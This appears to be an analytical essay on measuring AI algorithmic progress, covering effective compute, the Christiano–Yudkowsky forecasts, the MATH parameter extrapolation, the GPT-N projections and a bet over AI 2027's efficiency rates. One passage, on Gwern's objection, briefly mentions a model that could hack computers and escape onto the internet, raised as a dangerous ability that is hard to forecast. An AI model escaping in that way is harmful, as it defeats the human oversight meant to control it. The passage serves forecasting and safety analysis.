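We can also convert a difference into compute if we know k. The gap of 1.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5 corresponds to e^(1.05/0.168), or about 500 times the effective compute. Using the k from Llama 2 gives 190 times, and using the k from Llama 3.1 gives over 6,000.

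### What ten times the effective compute might buy

Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra training compute, but a factor of ten still doesn't tell anyone what the resulting AI could do. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from an AI safety research group, attempts a translation for AI systems that already match top human professionals. Its author calls the post more speculative than usual. One plausible way to spend a tenfold increase, it suggests, is to get all of the following together:

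- 3x more copies of the AI running at once
- 1.25x the speed
- a 20x better rank among human professionals

A 20x better rank means going from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 50th best. If these gains build up evenly, the same 4x increase in effective compute would give about 1.9x as many copies, 1.14x the speed and a 6x better rank.

Rank among humans can't measure further gains in an AI that is already better than everyone, so a Redwood Research analysis compares those gains to choosing the best professional from many Earths instead of one. Its author suspects that this makes progress beyond the human range look too slow, and generally prefers standard deviations, which measure how far someone is from the average. A tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations, along with the same gains in copies and speed.

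The two versions agree only in part of the range. In a profession of 2 million people with normally distributed ability, a gain of 1.2 standard deviations would move an average member from rank 1,000,000 to about 230,000, a 4x better rank. The same gain would move someone three standard deviations above average from rank 2,700 to about 27, a 100x better rank.

The figure of 1.2 comes from a few comparisons between models. GPT-4 scored around one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams taken by people, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. The steps from o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3 each raised scores on programming and maths tests by about one standard deviation. Other comparisons gave larger values per tenfold increase, with 2 to 6 standard deviations from the link between brain size and IQ and 2 to 4 from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program.

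## Forecasts stated in one measure and judged by another

Christiano did not specify which of these measures his 2021 prediction used, so whether it came true depends on the measure a judge picks. The public evidence up to 2026 supports the prediction if the gain means better text prediction, but probably contradicts it if the gain means higher scores in maths and science. Three other forecasts had a similar problem: an extrapolation about competition maths, a projection of how GPT-3's successors would score, and a bet about the pace of algorithmic progress.

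### Why Christiano expected small jumps and Yudkowsky large ones

Christiano's main reason was competition. In a small field, one team can easily do better than everyone before it, but as the field grows, more people look for ideas, and a small team needs more luck to find a big one that the others have missed. He counted AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and the transformer as big wins by small groups, but he thought the transformer's gain was much smaller and expected later gains to keep shrinking. He guessed that the advantage from one bright idea was already below 10x in machine translation and would be below 2x on the tasks through which AI eventually transforms the world.

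His other reason was that progress was getting more expensive. In December 2021 he tentatively put the cost of doubling a language model's quality at $10 million. He expected it to reach about $100 million within a few years and over $1 billion not long after that. A 4x gain is two doublings, so it would cost $200 million at $100 million per doubling. Christiano thought startups would still occasionally find a clever trick that achieved the same gain for very little money, but less and less often.

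Yudkowsky thought that many more ideas as good as the transformer remained to be found, but that few people were paid to look for them because employers prefer work with a predictable payoff. He expected general intelligence to need at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four. He said that without those insights, a GPT-like design would need far more than ten times the compute to get the same results, if it could get them at all. He compared the arrival of such an AI to the Wright Flyer, which flew when earlier machines had not. Trends in travel would not have shown when that would happen.

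Carl Shulman, another participant, replied that when thousands of people contribute ideas, the large and small ones average out into fairly steady progress. A huge leap from a single algorithm, just as AI was starting to speed up its own development, would be an additional coincidence.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also tried to define the conditions. Yudkowsky described a hundred startups with $10 billion in total, one of which finds a 10x improvement after spending $100 million. Christiano agreed that this was a small effort and would count. He was more worried about the measure, because he expected Yudkowsky to point to new applications that nobody had been tracking, in which Christiano would see little value and no break in any trend.

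Yudkowsky then invented a test case in which DeepMind releases an excellent translation system in 2023 and shows that it beat the previous best result with 12 times less training compute. But the previous best is a year old, and the new system also uses an unrelated improvement the old one lacked. Christiano wanted to know how good Google's own translator was by then and whether the new system was expensive. They ended the conversation without agreeing on a wording.

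### DeBERTa and the crowded field

A commenter objected that single ideas were still producing large gains, citing DeBERTa, a family of models that use the words on both sides of a position, while GPT-3 uses only those before it. DeBERTa's second version had beaten T5, the previous leader on the SuperGLUE language tasks, with an eighth of the parameters and a quarter of the compute. The commenter credited this mainly to a change in architecture.

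Christiano answered that he had meant a couple of years later. He also thought T5 was the wrong model to compare against, because RoBERTa, a model from 2019, had scored 84.6% on SuperGLUE with far fewer parameters. SuperGLUE was fairly new, and nobody seemed to have optimised the older models for it. He expected very large savings in model size when people first tried any recent benchmark, and small gains from single ideas once people had put more effort into it.

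That reply is harder to apply to CommonsenseQA, because the benchmark was already a few years old. The commenter noted that the third version of DeBERTa did far better on it than a fine-tuned GPT-3, despite being over 400 times smaller. They attributed the difference to roughly three ideas. If the ideas contributed equally, each would be equivalent to more than a 7x increase in parameters, which is still above Christiano's threshold.

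But the 400x is a poor measure of how much those ideas improved on the best earlier method. OpenAI built GPT-3 to write text, and a much smaller model that reads in both directions was already a better choice for this kind of question. RoBERTa would be a fairer baseline. If the 400x is read as a claim about loss, the comparison can't be made, because predicting a hidden word from the words on both sides is easier than predicting the next word.

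The commenter's general view was that ideas matter most on new, hard tasks and least on nearly solved ones. Christiano could accept much of that, but they disagreed about whether tasks would still be neglected by the time they became economically important.

### The 4x prediction in 2026

No published idea since 2021 clearly passes 4x when judged by loss. The closest was the move to Chinchilla's proportions, which was worth 2.0x to 3.9x and came after six months rather than a few years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the error in the earlier proportions went uncorrected until 2022 partly because finding it took a series of massive training runs, and partly because it mattered little until models became very large.

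Later improvements look smaller. The same essay puts mixture of experts at about 2x. A 2026 reply to it, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, puts Muon, a newer optimiser, at about 2x by itself. The two would reach 4x together if their gains multiplied, but the prediction was about single ideas. The reply also lists many recent techniques that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, including layers in which each token uses eight of 256 small experts plus one shared expert.

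Mixture of experts alone might exceed 4x at today's budgets, because its advantage grows with compute. That would not clearly support Yudkowsky, since the idea predates the prediction and Christiano cited it in 2021 as an example of a gain that was too small. Laboratories also keep many of their methods secret, so the public record can't rule out a larger jump.

Christiano's prediction probably failed when judged by task performance. OpenAI released its first reasoning model three years after the prediction, and Epoch AI's central estimate was that reasoning training gave a gain equivalent to about 10x more training compute, on benchmarks where many laboratories were competing. InstructGPT's 3,900x gain at following instructions is weaker evidence, because it came within months and on a measure that few people had tried to improve.

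The prediction could still be right on this reading, for two reasons. First, Epoch AI's estimates vary widely, and excluding the gain from writing longer answers lowers the central estimate to about 3.2x. Second, it is unclear whether reasoning training meets the condition of a small effort. The training added little compute to each model, but OpenAI has not published what the years of research behind it cost.

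Reading the forecast as a claim about task performance is closer to what the two men were arguing about. Christiano dismissed RETRO's 10x improvement because he thought it would matter much less for applications. By the same standard, a method that greatly improves maths scores without changing the loss should count against his forecast.

### 10³⁵ parameters for 40% on MATH

MATH is a set of secondary-school competition problems. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced it in 2021, estimated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%. In December 2021 a commenter used this figure to argue against Christiano. The commenter argued that a model with 100 trillion parameters would still be 21 orders of magnitude too small, so ideas would have to make up the difference, and expected many improvements of 1,000x or more. A PhD student had scored 40% and an Olympiad contestant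 close to 90% with brains of about the same size, which showed that a large gap could close without more hardware.

Christiano replied that 1,000x savings in model size would be unlikely if a large community were working on maths, and that such a community would form well before the work became economically important. He doubted that progress would be that fast even with few people working on it.

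The estimate can be reconstructed from the results Hendrycks and colleagues reported for two GPT-2 models: 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion. That is a gain of about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, gaining another 33 points takes 26 more tenfold increases, which gives about 10³⁵ parameters.

Later scores, as Google and OpenAI reported them, came from much smaller models:

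| Date | Model | MATH score | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% | A larger model |
| June 2022 | Minerva, the same size | 33.6% | PaLM with further training on scientific and mathematical text |
| June 2022 | Minerva with voting | 50.3% | The most common answer from many attempts |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, maths version | 80.6% | Specialised training |
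| May 2024 | The same, with selection | 91.1% | The best of 256 attempts, as chosen by another model |
| September 2024 | o1 | 94.8% | Reasoning training, with one attempt |

Minerva passed 40% about 15 months after the estimate, with roughly 2 × 10²³ times fewer parameters than the estimate called for. Yet the straight line predicted the effect of size alone quite well. It gives about 10% for a model with 540 billion parameters, and PaLM, at that size, scored 8.8%. The comparison is rough, because the GPT-2 models had been trained on maths problems and PaLM was only given a few examples. The extrapolation failed as a forecast of MATH scores because developers changed the training text, had models write out their steps, and used more compute on each question.

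The factor of 10²³ does not measure how good those ideas were. The line was almost flat, so a tiny change in the score greatly changes the predicted number of parameters. If the larger GPT-2 model had scored one point higher, the same calculation would have given about 10²⁴ parameters instead of 10³⁵. Davidson and colleagues' estimate of over 2,000x for cleaned scientific text with voting is more informative, though it too depends on how little ordinary models gain from scale. That estimate already exceeds the 1,000x that Christiano doubted, so the commenter was right about MATH, although the improvement took several ideas and a lot of extra compute per answer.

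### Projecting GPT-N from its loss

Other forecasters used the loss to predict task scores. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, published in 2020 by a writer using the name Lanrian, starts from the eight models that OpenAI trained for its GPT-3 paper. Lanrian fitted the models' scores to their loss rather than their size. All eight had read 300 billion tokens, far more than was efficient for the small ones, so a plot of score against size would have understated the benefit of scaling up efficiently. Lanrian then used Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws to estimate how much compute each loss would require.

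Predicting task performance from loss only works if two models with equal loss do equally well on tasks, even when one is smaller and was trained on more data. Lanrian stated this assumption and limited it to GPT-like transformers. Later evidence mostly supports it for those models.

The projection covered 11 kinds of task, such as translation, factual questions and reading comprehension. Lanrian rescaled the scores so that guessing scored zero, then fitted both straight lines and sigmoids to them. Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least 1,000 times more compute, at a cost of about $1 billion in 2020 prices. Lanrian thought models would more likely than not reach such scores with 100,000 to a million times more compute. Better methods and cheaper hardware might cut the cost of that larger increase to $1–10 billion within 5 to 10 years.

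GPT-4 offers a partial check. It was trained with about 63 times as much compute as GPT-3, and Lanrian had expected to be somewhat surprised if even 100 times as much were enough for near-perfect scores. OpenAI reported that HellaSwag scores rose from 79.3% for GPT-3 to 95.3% for GPT-4, which is about the human level. WinoGrande scores rose from 77.7% to 87.5%, leaving more room for improvement. HellaSwag scores therefore rose faster than Lanrian expected, while the WinoGrande result fits the projection better. But GPT-4 also used better methods, and OpenAI did not publish its loss on the text used for GPT-3, so outsiders can't tell whether the predicted link from compute to loss or from loss to score was wrong.

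Gwern raised a more basic objection in November 2021, after a commenter described GPT-3 as only a year or two ahead of the trend in perplexity on the Penn Treebank. He wrote an imaginary interview with a forecaster who can extend the trend indefinitely but can't say at what loss a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, which ability will appear next, or how much money a further fall in loss would earn. Gwern argued that the loss figures don't explain why a model should be useful at 0.80 bits but not at 0.90. He suspected that the smooth curve was the sum of hundreds or thousands of separate abilities, each with its own plateau and breakthrough.

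Yudkowsky agreed. He thought that after any sudden change, somebody could probably find a smooth trend beneath it, but that the trend would help predict the change only if people already knew where on the trend it would come.

The commenter replied that researchers do study how perplexity relates to other measures. In Google's work on a chatbot, perplexity was almost linearly related to people's ratings of how sensible and specific its replies were. Christiano said that forecasters usually extrapolate performance on the tasks they care about, and offered to predict benchmark scores, revenue or jobs. He wanted critics to propose other measurable quantities if those were the wrong ones.

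Lanrian's method partly answers Gwern's objection because it links losses to test scores. But it requires a test on which models have already started to improve. Among Lanrian's 11 categories, scores for arithmetic and for unscrambling letters stayed flat through the smaller models and then rose quickly. Lanrian took this as a sign that the tasks were narrow and depended on learning a trick, and warned that scaling could bring surprises if important future tasks were similar.

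Hacking is harder to forecast than arithmetic because it combines many skills. To relate hacking ability to loss, someone would have to build a graded set of hacking tasks, including some that current models can partly do. Van Adrichem and colleagues used hints to get a signal from models that would otherwise score zero, but they tested this on problems with known solutions. Gwern's objection therefore holds against forecasts of dangerous abilities from the loss alone, but it doesn't show that these abilities can't be predicted from better measurements.

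### The bet under *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and several co-authors, describes how AI might overtake people at all tasks by the end of 2027. The scenario relies on algorithmic progress, which it defines as getting more performance from the same compute. The definition also covers paradigm changes and results that older methods could not achieve at all.

Three different rates came up in the scenario and the discussion of it:

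- Research speed: a "progress multiplier" of 1.5 means that a company using AI makes as much research progress in one week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half.
- Price: a footnote in *AI 2027* says that the cost to customers of reaching an existing level of ability falls about 50x a year, and credits Epoch AI for the figure.
- Training efficiency: in the comments, both a critic and one of the forecasters used 4.6x a year as the rate implied by the forecasting model.

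The critic doubted the last of these and offered a bet, with Chinchilla as the baseline. At 4.6x a year, efficiency should have improved about 114x in the three years since Chinchilla's release. The critic would lose the whole stake if anyone demonstrated a 60x improvement, which would mean matching Chinchilla with about 10²² FLOP. The bet would start to pay the critic only around April 2026. By then, according to the critic, the model implied an improvement of nearly 500x, and the critic would still have lost at 150x.

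The forecaster replied that the model was a simplification and did not represent everything its makers believed. The forecaster also said that allowing for uncertainty about software progress would have improved the model but not changed the main conclusions.

Another commenter objected that the proposed tests didn't measure how useful a model was for software engineering or AI research, and might miss gains from reinforcement learning. The commenter suggested agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and gave SWE-bench (a set of real programming problems) and METR's tasks as examples. The commenter reasoned that because GPT-4 was two years old, a model trained with a tenth of its compute should now perform as well. The commenter then noticed that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models already seemed to meet this condition, and asked whether the bet was over.

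The disagreement continued even on the new terms. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute and V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴, or 5.9x less. R1 is V3 with reasoning training, which the commenter thought added about a sixth to the compute, so R1 took about 5x less than GPT-4. The critic pointed out that even a rate of 3.5x a year would give a reduction of about 9x over the 1.75 years between GPT-4 and V3. At 4.6x a year, the reduction would be about 14x.

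V3 was better than GPT-4, so 5.9x, or 2.8x a year, is a minimum for the whole recipe. Converting V3's lead into compute might have raised the figure to 9x or 14x, but nobody in the exchange did this. The critic also suspected V3 of undisclosed distillation, in which case the total omits some of the compute that produced V3's abilities.

Changing the baseline from Chinchilla to GPT-4 affected the bet's apparent outcome more than changing the task did. The commenter thought that V3 also beat GPT-4 on MMLU, so the bet would have looked equally settled on an ordinary knowledge test. Perplexities for the two models weren't comparable. The critic had chosen Chinchilla because its developers had tried to use compute efficiently, and argued that GPT-4's developers had not. The commenter thought GPT-4 was efficient for its time. If the critic was right, part of the 5.9x reflects compute wasted on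 GPT-4 rather than progress since. V3's success on agentic tasks was good evidence of progress, but it didn't settle the original bet about matching Chinchilla.

### A 4x forecast that someone can resolve

A forecast can go wrong even when it contains a number. The prediction market question *Will a language model comparable to GPT-4 be trained* asks whether this will happen by 2028 with about a tenth of the energy GPT-4 used. Any result within roughly one order of magnitude of that threshold counts, so read literally, a model that used as much energy as GPT-4 could qualify. More efficient chips could also produce a "yes" without any better training method.

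The forecasting question *If the experiment in the Chinchilla paper is repeated* is more precise. It would resolve as "yes" if a credible repeat before 2026 found a data exponent β above 0.32, which was meant to test whether models had learned to use data more efficiently. The published value was 0.28, but Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the original experiments gives 0.37. An exact repeat with 2022 methods would therefore probably have resolved the question as "yes", even if models had not become more data-efficient.

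Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a better example of a forecast in a comment on catch-up progress. He predicted the smallest training compute with which any model would have scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index by 29 September 2026. His central estimate was 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. He noted that this relied on the index behaving predictably, so such a forecast should also name the version of the index.

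Christiano's prediction needs a few more terms, because it concerns a single idea and the effort behind it. A version for the years ahead might begin: "Before 2030, no team will publish a single new training method that passes this test." The test could take either of these forms:

| Term | Loss version | Task version |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Bits per byte on text written after both models' training data ends | Percentage correct on 2,000 new maths and science questions |
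| Baseline | The best recipe published in the previous 12 months, with the same training text and equally careful tuning | The same, including its usual fine-tuning |
| Scale | 10²³ FLOP for the new method | 10²³ FLOP for the new method |
| Direction | The old recipe still does worse with 4 × 10²³ FLOP | The old recipe still does worse with 4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Costs counted | All training, any teacher model and any retrieval index; at most 1.5x the old recipe's compute per token in use | All training, including reinforcement learning and any teacher model; at most 1.5x the old recipe's compute per answer |
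| Effort | At most 1% of what the field has spent on the problem | At most 1% of what the field has spent on the problem |

The 1% comes from Yudkowsky's startup, which spent $100 million out of $10 billion. That percentage would be the hardest term to check, and we might have to count researchers instead of spending.

The test needs only two training runs, one with the new method at 10²³ FLOP and one with the old recipe at 4 × 10²³ FLOP, with no need to fit a curve or estimate an irreducible loss. A test of the saving would instead check whether the new method at 2.5 × 10²² FLOP matches the old recipe at 10²³ FLOP.

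The forecast also needs a rule for close results. Under the 2024 refit, a chance difference of 0.005 nats between two runs with losses near 2.0 changes the multiplier by about 20%. The forecast should therefore specify that multipliers between roughly 3.3x and 4.9x are too close to call, or require repeated runs. In the task version, the old recipe should score near the middle of the scale, where a point or two corresponds to only a small difference in compute.

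The 10x gain from reasoning training would probably count against Christiano if compute per answer were unlimited, but probably not if it were limited to 1.5x. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's longer answers exceed that limit even without extended thinking.
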